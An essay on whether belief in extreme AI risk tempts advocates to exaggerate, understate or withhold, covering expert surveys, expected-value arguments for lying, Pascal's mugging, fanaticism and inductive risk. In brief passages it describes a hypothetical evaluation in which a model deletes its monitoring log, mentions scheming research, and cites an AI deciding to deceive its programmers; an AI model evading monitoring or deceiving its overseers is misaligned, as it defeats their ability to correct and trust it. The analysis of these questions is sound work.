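# Do Extreme Stakes Corrupt Honest Risk Communication in AI Safety?

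## The accusation and what would count as evidence for it

AI safety is the effort to prevent severe harm from artificial intelligence. Many people who work on it think AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Anyone who believes AI poses such a risk has an unusually strong reason to persuade others, and it is fair to ask whether that makes them less honest.

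Critics have made two opposite accusations. One is that advocates inflate the danger. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reported that in October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", that is, of using public fear to obtain rules that shut out competitors. In August 2026, after Sacks had left that post, Fortune (2026) reported that the charge had been repeated. Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed. Other critics allege poor judgement more than dishonesty. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that AI carries many real risks but thinks constant talk of extinction has made matters worse.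 The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, calls predictions that AI will soon kill everyone irresponsible and objects to their "unwarranted certainty".

The opposite accusation is that worried people hide how worried they are. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but voice fear in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed that remark alongside critics' view that the companies are hyping their products to raise their valuations. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), then backed Coxon in a public post and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent.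 Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many observers saw the post as either a blunder or deliberate "fear marketing" ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing.

Critics can read a blunt statement about AI risk as marketing and a mild one as concealment. Unless someone says beforehand what would count as evidence, nothing a worried researcher says could clear them of both charges.

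### Who is speaking, and to whom

The AI safety community is a loose group of researchers, nonprofits, funders, forum writers and AI company staff who work to prevent severe harm from AI, with no membership list or spokesman. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how closely they are connected. Much of the work happens inside the companies that build the most capable systems. Nonprofits such as METR, which tests those systems, draw staff from the same companies and from the same few donors' circles. The largest of these donors, Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy), has put more than $205 million into the area since January 2024 and is also Transformer's main funder. Paul Christiano has worked at OpenAI, founded the nonprofit from which METR grew, led safety work at a US government centre and, in September 2026, joined OpenAI's board. Careers like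 his make it hard to tell which of a person's interests is behind a given statement.

The audiences vary as much as the speakers. Coxon's posts drew more than 170 million views. Senator Bernie Sanders called other senators to a briefing on AI's dangers. Jack Clark of Anthropic reported that about 1,337 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help pace the technology's progress. Donors and fellow researchers read the same people's grant applications and forum posts. The same number can mean different things to different audiences. Axios notes that inside an AI company "10 percent" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent, while most people outside hear a safety alarm, as they would if an aircraft maker gave those odds for its next plane.

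### Honest risk communication and four ways to fail at it

Honest risk communication means conveying one's credence, its basis and its uncertainty. A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim. Its basis may be an experiment, a chain of argument or a hunch, and listeners need to know which. Its uncertainty is roughly how far the credence would move if the person learned more.

A person can meet this standard and still be wrong. Whether someone's credences deserve trust depends on calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches outcomes. When a well-calibrated person gives each of many claims a 70 percent chance, about 70 percent of those claims turn out to be true. Nobody can score forecasts of human extinction this way, so readers have to judge their reliability indirectly.

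A researcher who privately puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10 percent but tells a senator it is 50 percent is lying. Exaggeration means conveying more danger or more certainty than the evidence supports, even if every sentence is true. The researcher might tell the senator that "experts put the risk as high as 99.9 percent", when that figure comes from one expert, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his estimate alongside that of Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning and puts the risk below 0.01 percent. Understatement means conveying less danger or less certainty than the speaker believes the evidence supports, as when the researcher tells a journalist only that AI "raises some long-term questions". The researcher might also stay silent about a flaw in a colleague's experiment on deceptive AI because a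 safety bill relies on the result. This is a form of self-censorship, which means withholding a relevant belief or criticism because of what might follow from saying it.

These failures require different kinds of evidence. To show that someone lied about a risk or understated it, one needs some record of what they privately believed. To show exaggeration, one can compare the speaker's words with the evidence, and private belief matters less because people may exaggerate sincerely. Transformer quotes a group of researchers who warn of this in studies of "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues its own goals. They write that authors who already fear such behaviour may be prone to over-interpret ambiguous results as signs of it. Silence leaves very little evidence, and most of it comes from people who later explain why they kept quiet.

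### How likely people think a catastrophe is

Surveys of AI researchers show roughly what a speaker could say without straying far from expert opinion, but the answers depend heavily on who responds and on what "catastrophe" means.

The best-known survey series covers researchers who have published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues) reports the October 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports answers given in May and June 2026 by a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates over several rounds; 272 experts took part in late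 2025.

| Source | Outcome in the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | By 2050, an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | Median expert: 62% |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | By 2030, a catastrophic outcome, such as over 1 million deaths or over $100 billion in losses | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| Forecasting Research Institute | By 2100, AI causes a catastrophe in which over 10% of people die within five years | Median expert: 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
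| Sandkühler and colleagues | AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median: 5% or 10%, depending on wording |

A speaker who takes a figure from the top of this table and attaches the word "extinction" has exaggerated, even if the figure is accurate. Small changes in a question's wording also affect the answers. Sandkühler and colleagues gave randomly chosen groups different versions of the extinction question. When they asked about "future AI advances" in general, the median answer was 5 percent. When they asked only about extinction or disempowerment through human inability to control AI, it was 10 percent, although the narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one that contains it. Averages also mislead. When the question set a limit of 100 years, the median was 5 percent but the mean was 14.4 percent, because a minority of very high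 answers pulled the mean up.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported criticism of the 2023 survey's framing and of the funding ties of AI Impacts, which runs the survey series. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that 15 percent of those invited took part, and that respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines had the same 5 percent median as everyone else. This is fairly good evidence against the suspicion that alarmed people were overrepresented in the sample. It also raises the question of what the 5 percent is based on, since people who had barely considered the matter gave the same median. The blogger Scott Alexander reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that in the next round, held in 2024 with 1,580 respondents, over half put the chance of extinction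 or similar disempowerment at 10 percent or more.

A different question produced much calmer answers. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what one thing about AI worried them most, and only 3 percent named existential risk. The response rate was low, about 4 percent by AI Impacts' account. Still, the two results need not conflict, because a person can give extinction a 5 percent chance and worry more about misinformation, which is already here. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found the same mixture among 111 AI experts. In that survey, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. On a five-point scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, academics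 averaged 3.27, industry staff 3.57 and AI safety researchers 1.57. Only about ten safety researchers took part, most of them from a single fellowship programme, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Some gap is unsurprising, since people who think the danger is small seldom make a career of preventing it.

Prominent advocates tend to give higher figures than the typical researcher. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of deep learning, has said 10 to 20 percent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Christiano at 46 percent and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writings helped found the field, at above 95 percent, but warns that these people do not all mean the same thing by "doom".

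The figures bear on a common description of AI safety as a worry about tiny probabilities of vast harm. That description fits some of the arguments, which rest on expected value, calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and the total grows enormously if one also counts the future generations who would never live. But someone who believes the chance is 10 percent doesn't need to count future generations or calculate expected value. The expected deaths among people now alive would be 800 million, and most people would call a 10 percent chance of dying a serious danger anyway. Very small probabilities do apply to the chance that one person's article, donation or vote changes the outcome. An advocate can put the danger at 20 percent and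 the chance that a single speech changes the outcome at one in ten million.

### Telling the stakes apart from other causes

Even if some advocates exaggerate or hide their fears, it does not follow that the stakes made them do it. Money, careers, politics and the wish for attention distort communication in every field. Former OpenAI staff described such pressures to Transformer. One recalled policy, communications and legal staff combing through papers before release and commenting mostly on appearances rather than rigour. Another said that the bar was far lower for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. An ordinary commercial motive is enough to explain the resulting understatement of danger.

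Alexander argues that money cannot explain the warnings. Academics without company ties are as worried as company staff. Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before either OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and risked $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a non-disparagement clause, so that he could warn about AI. LeCun, who is not worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. This is good evidence that the concern is sincere, but much weaker evidence that sincere people describe the danger accurately. In one respect it makes the suspicion about stakes more pressing, because only someone who believes that everyone might die could bend the truth for that reason.

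Only two kinds of evidence could show that the stakes cause the distortion. One would be that, among people with similar jobs, incomes and audiences, those who think more is at risk make claims that stray further from their private probability estimates or from the evidence. The other would be people citing the stakes as their reason for distorting or withholding something.

Tone is a poor measure of distortion, since a person with a credence of 50 percent should sound more alarmed than a person with a credence of 1 percent. The comparison also has to hold other motives constant. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in support of Coxon that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. But senior staff are also likely to hold more stock, see more unreleased models and face more reporters, so any of these differences might explain why they spoke less candidly than their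 juniors, if they did. It would be better to compare colleagues of equal rank but different credences, or one person's statements before and after a change of mind. Better still, an experimenter can randomly assign participants to be told that more or less is at stake, then observe what they are willing to say.

The reasons people give should be treated with some caution, because "I was trying to save humanity" sounds nobler than "I was afraid for my job", and people may believe the nobler version of their own motives. An admission is stronger evidence when it is made in private or to the speaker's disadvantage. The suspicion that extreme stakes corrupt honesty would be much weaker if people who expect no catastrophe exaggerated, softened and withheld what they know about their own projects just as often.

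## How vast stakes can make dishonesty look worthwhile

A person who wants to prevent a catastrophe can argue for dishonesty with three numbers. Suppose the researcher who believes the risk is 10 percent, but is tempted to say 50, is about to testify to senators on a bill that would require safety tests for powerful AI systems. Let *a* be how much the inflated figure raises the bill's chance of passing, *r* how much passing the bill would lower the chance of catastrophe, and *V* the number of people the catastrophe would kill. The expected number of lives saved by inflating the figure is *a* × *r* × *V*.

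Nobody has measured these quantities, so the values here are only illustrations. If *V* is 8 billion, roughly everyone alive, and *a* and *r* are each one in a thousand, her exaggeration has one chance in a million of preventing the catastrophe, which is worth 8,000 expected lives. She can weigh this against the ordinary harms of lying, such as the wrong she does the senators and the risk to her career, but if she treats those harms as a fixed amount, the gain outweighs them. Even if she thought the lie as bad as a hundred deaths, the gain would be 80 times larger. If she also counts 10 quadrillion people who might live in the future, the gain rises to 10 billion expected lives, more than any fixed amount of harm she could plausibly assign to the lie.

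### What discovery does to the sum

So far the testimony has no aftermath. Now let *d* be the probability that someone exposes the exaggeration, and *b* the amount by which exposure lowers the chance of a later policy that would cut the risk by the same *r*. The expected loss is *d* × *b* × *r* × *V*. Subtracting it from the gain leaves

*V* × *r* × (*a* − *d* × *b*).

If *d* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.01, *d* × *b* is 0.003, three times *a*. The exaggeration now loses 16,000 expected lives. Because *V* multiplies both the loss and the gain, a worse catastrophe increases the size of the total but cannot turn a loss into a gain.

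| Illustrative assumptions (*r* = 0.001 throughout) | Net expected lives |
|---|---|
| *V* = 8 billion, *a* = 0.001, no chance of discovery | +8,000 |
| *V* = 8 billion, *a* = 0.001, *d* = 0.3, *b* = 0.01 | −16,000 |
| *V* = 10 quadrillion, *a* = 0.001, *d* = 0.3, *b* = 0.01 | −20 billion |
| *V* = 8 billion, *a* = 0.005, *d* = 0.3, *b* = 0.01 | +16,000 |

The argument from vast stakes therefore depends on counting the effects of a lie inconsistently. It multiplies the lie's benefit by the number of people alive but treats the loss of trust as an embarrassment of fixed size, even though losing trust also makes the same catastrophe harder to prevent.

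This doesn't show that honesty always leads to the better expected outcome. In the last row of the table, raising *a* from one in a thousand to five in a thousand turns the loss into a gain, and no witness before a committee could tell those two values apart. Researchers have tried to measure how much false alarms reduce credibility, but no experiment will determine *b* for a particular hearing. The numbers have to be guessed by a witness who wants the bill to pass.

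The result also depends on whether there is a later policy to lose. A researcher who expects the catastrophe within two years may think this bill is the last one that matters. For her, *b* is irrelevant, and the original gain of 8,000 lives returns. Believing that time is short may therefore strain honesty more than believing that the stakes are large. The lie looks worse if there are ten later bills, or if exposure would discredit colleagues who told the truth. Senators who believe the risk is 50 percent will also accept harsher measures than senators who believe it is 10 percent. If those measures do more harm than good, *r* is negative and the lie does damage even if nobody discovers it.

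The same formula applies to silence. If the researcher says nothing about the flaw in a colleague's experiment, *a* is the amount by which her silence helps the bill that relies on it, and *d* is the chance that people discover both the flaw and that she knew about it. Since silence leaves few traces, *d* is probably lower than for a false statement, which makes silence more tempting. Silence can also do harm that is easy to miss, because a bill that rests on a faulty result may address the wrong danger. For understatement, *a* is the amount by which sounding moderate makes officials more willing to act, and *d* is the chance that her private fears become public, as happened to some of Jacob Coxon's colleagues when he described how they talked in private. One person could thus use the same *V* to justify both overstating the risk to a crowd, at 50 percent, and understating it to a minister,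 at 1 percent.

### Pascal's mugging

In the simple version of the calculation, a one-in-a-million influence outweighs everything else the researcher cares about. This kind of reasoning leads to a philosophical puzzle that Eliezer Yudkowsky named in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. He wrote that he had no satisfactory solution. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the puzzle into a dialogue between the mathematician Blaise Pascal and an unarmed mugger.

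The mugger instead offers to give Pascal ten times the value of his wallet tomorrow if he hands it over now. Pascal refuses because he sees perhaps a one-in-a-thousand chance that the mugger will honour the promise. When the offer rises to 2,000 times the value, he lowers his estimate, since he doubts the man has that much money. The mugger then claims magical powers and asks how likely it is that he has them and will keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal answers one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. The 10 livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal, so his expected profit is nearly 100 happy days, and he hands over the wallet.

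Pascal's early caution would also help people who hear warnings about AI. If a speaker can gain by naming a bigger disaster, listeners should give the bigger claim a lower credence. The mugger wins only by getting him to commit to a credence before Pascal hears the number.

The mugging also works without magic. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a mugger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that a plague will wipe out humanity unless he buys the mugger a pint, because the brewery also makes the vaccine and is £2 short on its electricity bill. The descendant gives the plague a one in a billion chance and the brewery story one in a million. The combined chance is one in a quadrillion, so with 10 quadrillion future lives at stake, buying the pint saves ten expected lives. The mugger adds that every ordinary choice carries some minute chance of causing extinction. Driving to one shop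 rather than another, for example, might lead to a collision with an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. He warns that the descendant might even have to commit murder if the expected values favoured it, and anyone who accepted that could hardly object to a misleading statistic.

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, propose a "many muggers" answer. It is modelled on an old objection to Pascal's wager, that for every god who rewards belief there might be another who punishes it. Applied to exaggeration, the answer is that any story in which a lie saves humanity has a counterpart in which the lie dooms it, perhaps because its exposure discredits the one warning that mattered. Balfour's Pascal tries a similar defence, but the mugger replies that opposite stories need not be equally likely, and that the smallest difference between them settles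 the choice for someone who maximises expected value.

### The dispute over fanaticism

In decision theory, fanaticism is the view that even a tiny chance of a large enough good can outweigh any certain good. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, also gives a version for disasters, in which for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is even worse. This is the version that matters to people who fear extinction.

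Most people find this absurd, and Wilkinson (2022) grants in *In defense of fanaticism* that it looks that way. In his main example, a donor can either spend $2,000 to prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund speculative research that might one day let blissful minds run on positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is one in 10^100, provided enough minds would benefit. Wilkinson thinks the intuition against this deserves little weight because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, many respondents rated an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm as no worse than one with no risk. In another, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of catastrophic loss.

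The stronger part of the case is that every alternative is also hard to accept. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years with a probability about 0.1 percent lower again. Each swap looks worthwhile. After 50,000 such swaps, the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and dies that night. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it implies that every swap is worth making, which is almost exactly what Wilkinson calls fanaticism. To avoid this, a theory must either imply that some swap is not worth making, however large the prize, which they call timidity, or allow that A can be better than B, and B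 better than C, without A being better than C.

Timidity has implausible implications, though it sounds sensible at first. Suppose a raffle gives a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives. It would surely be better if a win saved 10,000 lives, even if one win in a hundred went wrong and saved only 999. Each further round of changes multiplies the main prize by ten and takes one more life off the faulty win. After 1,000 rounds, the faulty win saves nobody, and the raffle offers a 9.9 percent chance of saving an astronomical number of people. Every step was an improvement, yet a timid theory can imply that the final raffle is no better than the original. Timidity can also make the value of helping people here depend on how many good lives there are in distant galaxies that nobody can affect.

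Recklessness has its own problems. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a reckless theory must rank any chance, however small, of an infinite reward above any finite good. They also argue that if people handle their moral uncertainty by maximising expected utility, anyone with the slightest credence in recklessness ends up acting recklessly.

Calling the 8,000-lives argument fanatical is therefore not enough to dismiss it. But a proof that tiny chances count would not justify lying. Beckstead and Thomas ask which prospects are better, without committing to the view that people should always choose the best one. Tiny chances of harm would also count. In the illustration above, the researcher's exaggeration has a one-in-a-million chance of averting the catastrophe and a three-in-a-million chance of spoiling a later opportunity to avert it. A consistent fanatic has to compare these two probabilities,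 and in practice nobody knows either of them.

### How much the future adds

In the most ambitious versions of the argument, *V* includes everyone who might ever live. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that such estimates are far too high. He disputes, among others, Bostrom's 2013 claim that cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. Bostrom assumed a population of one billion on Earth for another billion years, which gives about 10 quadrillion future lives, and multiplied that number by the risk reduction of one in 100 million.

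Thorstad, who has also written a series on exaggerated risk estimates, objects first that this treats the risk over a billion years as a single event, when humanity would have to survive each of 10 million centuries in turn. Even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long requires a risk of no more than about two in a million per century. Many people who worry about existential risk put this century's risk at 15 to 20 percent. The seemingly minute reduction is therefore enormous, and it depends on future generations whom nobody alive today controls.

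His second correction accounts for background risk. Preventing one kind of catastrophe is worth less if another is likely to follow. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had estimated the value of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological extinction by a relative 1 percent. In one of their models, each year of human life saved cost between $18 and $50. Thorstad kept their other assumptions and added a total extinction risk of 20 percent per century, which raised the cost to between $7,100 and $20,000. When he also assumed that the spending would lower the risk only in this century, the cost rose to between $35,000 and $100,000. The best global health charities, by comparison, save a year of life for about $100.

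The third correction concerns population. The philosopher William MacAskill pictured future humanity as five million stick figures, each standing for 10 billion people. This picture assumes the population stays near 10 billion for 500 million years, but birth rates are falling almost everywhere. In a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, enough for two or three stick figures.

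Advocates who appeal to billions of future years weaken that appeal if they exaggerate the risk of extinction in every century, because a higher risk means a shorter expected future. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad works through a simple model in which every century has the same value and the same risk of extinction. If the risk is 20 percent, humanity can expect about four more centuries, and if it is 0.1 percent, nearly a thousand. In this model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth of its level is worth a tenth of a century, whatever the level was. When the risk is higher, the same proportional cut averts more of it but saves a shorter future, and the two effects cancel exactly. In several variants of the model, higher risk lowers the value of prevention.

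Thorstad thinks the best reply to his argument is that the danger may be temporary. If humanity is in a "time of perils", with high risk now and very low risk afterwards, it can expect a long future if it survives the present danger. Suppose the risk is 20 percent this century and 0.1 percent in every later one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18 percent, is then worth about 20 centuries, 200 times as much as in the simple model. Thorstad considers this hypothesis poorly supported. He also concedes that digital minds might multiply in a way that humans don't if people designed them to value expansion, which would weaken his third correction.

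The dispute matters a great deal for arguments based on unborn generations but very little for the researcher in the opening example, because the 8 billion people in her calculation are already alive. Thorstad's corrections can reduce *V* by many orders of magnitude and still leave it large enough to make dishonesty tempting.

### Honesty as a constraint or a rule

Most people treat honesty as a constraint, a limit on what they may do even for a very good end, rather than deciding whether to lie by multiplying probabilities. A surgeon, similarly, may not kill one patient to save five others with the organs. For someone who holds this view, 8,000 expected lives are not the kind of reason that can justify a lie. The view is compatible with everything Wilkinson argues, since a person can agree that one prospect is better and still think it wrong to bring it about by deceiving someone.

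Few people hold the constraint against lying without exceptions. Immanuel Kant thought it wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding, and most readers have disagreed with him. But if saving enough lives can justify a lie, large stakes can again seem to justify lying. The researcher's case is weaker than Kant's example, though, because a lie to the murderer is likely to save a particular person, and the murderer has no claim to the truth. Her lie has one chance in a million of saving anyone, and the senators have done nothing to forfeit their claim to the truth. The constraint's greater weakness is that it forbids only lies. The researcher could still quote only the highest expert estimate to the senators, or keep quiet about her colleague's experiment. The constraint would have to forbid misleading people, and she would still have to judge when silence is misleading.

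Yudkowsky defends honesty on different grounds. He is a consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, and he thinks an AI catastrophe is very likely, so the argument for lying ought to tempt him more than almost anyone. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), he argues that people run on "corrupted hardware" because evolution shaped them to believe sincerely that they are acting for the good of the tribe when they are helping themselves. The feeling that breaking a rule would be best for everyone is therefore weak evidence that it would be. He concludes that people who know this about themselves should adopt a rule such as "do not cheat to seize power, even for the good of the tribe" and keep to it even when an exception looks justified. He regards this as consequentialism applied to habits of thought instead of single acts.

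The evolutionary explanation is speculative, but the rule requires only the weaker claim that people misjudge in their own favour, which here means overestimating *a* and underestimating *d* and *b*. Because the answer depends on differences of a few thousandths, even a mild bias is enough to reverse it.

In *Ethical Injunctions* (2008), Yudkowsky reports that people have told him he should "lie about the Singularity", the arrival of superhuman intelligence, because it would win more support for the greater good. He answers that they have no idea of the risks. He argues that a lie needs further lies to protect it from every fact that might expose it, and that lying may work several times and then fail in a way the liar never imagined, losing more than all the earlier lies gained.

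Yudkowsky raises the obvious objection that people who know they are biased and that lies can backfire could account for both, then lie whenever the corrected calculation still favors it. He replies that the same biased mind would be making the correction. He compares the case to an unfinished AI that concludes it should deceive its programmers, who would want it to shut down at that point rather than consider whether this deception might be justified. The reply is persuasive about decisions made under temptation, but less so about rules that people write calmly and in advance, which could include exceptions. Yudkowsky himself says he cannot endorse rules that bind in every possible situation.

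Another argument for a rule does not depend on bias. LessWrong's reference entry *ethical injunction* gives the example of a murderer who confesses to a priest because he expects the priest not to testify. If priests made exceptions for murder, murderers would not confess and there would be nothing to reveal, even though breaking the rule just once might seem to do some good. Expert testimony works in a similar way. A senator gives weight to the researcher's 50 percent because the senator assumes that researchers report what they believe. If researchers were known to inflate their figures whenever the stakes were high, the senator would discount all their figures, including an honest 50 percent, and *a* would shrink towards zero. One secret liar can still benefit from everyone else's honesty, so this is more a reason for a community to enforce the rule than for each member to obey it.

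Neither argument shows how people behave. Someone who had decided to lie for the greater good would also have reason to publish essays praising honesty.

### If the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent

Another way to stop the calculation is to ignore very small probabilities. Philosophers call this Nicolausian discounting, after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in a letter of 1714. It lets us refuse the mugger. But Beckstead and Thomas point out that describing outcomes in enough detail can push the probability of each one below the threshold, so that nothing counts. Their repaired version ignores only the extreme ends of the range of outcomes, but it is still a form of timidity and has the same problems as in the raffle.

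No reasonable threshold would exclude a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, but one might exclude the much smaller chance that a lie affects the outcome. If the researcher ignores everything less likely than one in 100,000, she ignores both the one-in-a-million chance that her lie averts the catastrophe and the three-in-a-million chance that its exposure causes harm. The ordinary objections to lying remain, and they are enough to decide against it.

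But the same threshold would also make honest testimony pointless whenever its influence is equally small. In *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, Kokotajlo (2018) observed that it is hard to find a view that undermines the case for the usual projects to protect the long-term future without also undermining the case for seat belts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* likewise compares work on such causes to voting. A thousand advocates who each have a one-in-a-million chance of averting a catastrophe may together have about a one-in-a-thousand chance, so it would be odd for each of them to treat the effort as worthless.

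Discounting also gives no protection when one person has real influence. Suppose a government will follow a single scientist's advice, an inflated figure would raise the chance of a treaty by 50 percentage points, and the treaty would cut the risk from 10 percent to 5 percent. The lie then has a 2.5 percent chance of preventing the catastrophe, which would save 200 million lives in expectation. Taking that seriously doesn't require fanaticism, and Thorstad's corrections don't apply because all of those people are alive today. Exposure would reverse the result only if *d* × *b* were greater than one half, for instance if discovery were certain and reduced the chance of an equally good treaty later by more than 50 percentage points.

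Only the constraint and the rule can still justify honesty in this case. The constraint holds if 200 million expected lives are not enough to override it, and people will disagree about that. The rule holds if the scientist cannot trust the estimate that the lie would raise the chance of a treaty by one half. There is good reason to distrust it, because most people who believe that everything depends on them are wrong.

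Yudkowsky discusses a wartime case of deception under high stakes. In 1944 the Norwegian saboteur Knut Haukelid and three others boarded a civilian ferry, the *Hydro*, to sink a cargo of heavy water that Germany wanted for its atomic programme. When a watchman found them, Haukelid told him they were escaping the Gestapo, and the watchman let them stay. Haukelid considered warning him but decided that it might endanger the mission, and shook his hand. Eighteen people died when the ferry sank. Yudkowsky writes that he cannot say a word against the decision, although he also thinks Germany very likely would not have built a bomb anyway. He treats the case as a possible exception to the rule against killing someone who has helped you. He knows of nobody who has knowingly faced an exception to a second rule, that the only reason you should offer people for believing a claim is that it is probably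 true.

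## When high stakes justify speaking on weaker evidence

A rule that people should say only what is probably true leaves open how probable a claim must be. Most people would want to be far more than 51 percent sure that a town's water is safe before saying so, but would tell the town to boil its water for a day at a far lower chance of contamination. Philosophers have argued since the middle of the twentieth century that scientists should reason this way too. If they are right, a person who fears an AI catastrophe can honestly speak up on weaker evidence than a less serious subject would require. It is harder to settle how much weaker the evidence can be, and what the person may then say.

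### The argument from inductive risk

Inductive risk is the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. The philosopher Carl Hempel introduced the term in the 1960s, but Richard Rudner had already argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists must weigh this risk. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of their work, he says, and evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner concludes that scientists make moral judgements in their role as scientists.

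Rudner compares the claim that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The first needs much stronger evidence because a mistake could kill people. He also wonders what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists required for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they consciously asked themselves that question.

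His conclusion contradicts the value-free ideal, the view that moral and political values should not affect how scientists judge evidence, though they may influence which questions scientists study and what they may do to the people and animals in their experiments. The philosopher Heather Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, objects that everyone else has to consider the consequences of error. Emergency rooms treat many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack so that they miss very few who are. Courts accept the opposite error, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

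Values can also matter before anyone announces a conclusion. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, describes a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, a widespread pollutant, for two years and then looked for liver tumours under a microscope. Pathologists re-examined the same slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 at the paper industry's request, and got different counts. In 1990, seven experts disagreed so much that they classified the slides by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after this count. Calling every borderline slide cancerous would probably overstate dioxin's danger and cost industry money, while calling every one harmless would probably understate the danger and put public health at risk. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have solved this problem, since the higher doses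 left other damage that they could recognise.

An AI evaluation can produce the same kind of borderline result. Suppose a company wants to know whether a new model will evade the software that monitors it. A safety team gives the model 200 simulated office tasks, and it deletes the monitoring log in six of them. The disk was nearly full each time, so the model may only have been freeing space, and its written reasoning fits either explanation. After reading the transcripts, the lead evaluator estimates a 5 percent chance that the model would deliberately evade monitoring in real use. She has to decide whether to warn the company's board.

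### Where the threshold lies

Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss, which here means staying silent about a real danger. If the evaluator warns, she risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*. If she stays silent, she risks a miss, with an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Warning is the better choice when *p* × *M* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as saying that

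*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a false alarm and a missed danger are equally bad, a person should warn others only when the danger is more likely than not. The probability needed to justify a warning falls quickly as missing the danger becomes worse than raising a false alarm.

| Cost of a miss, if a false alarm costs 1 | Warn if the chance of danger is above | Declare the model safe only if the chance of safety is above |
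|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | about 0.0001%, or one in a million | about 99.9999% |

The evaluator's 5 percent estimate is too low to justify a warning in the first row, but it is 50 times the minimum needed in the second. She and a colleague could agree completely about the evidence and still disagree about whether to warn.

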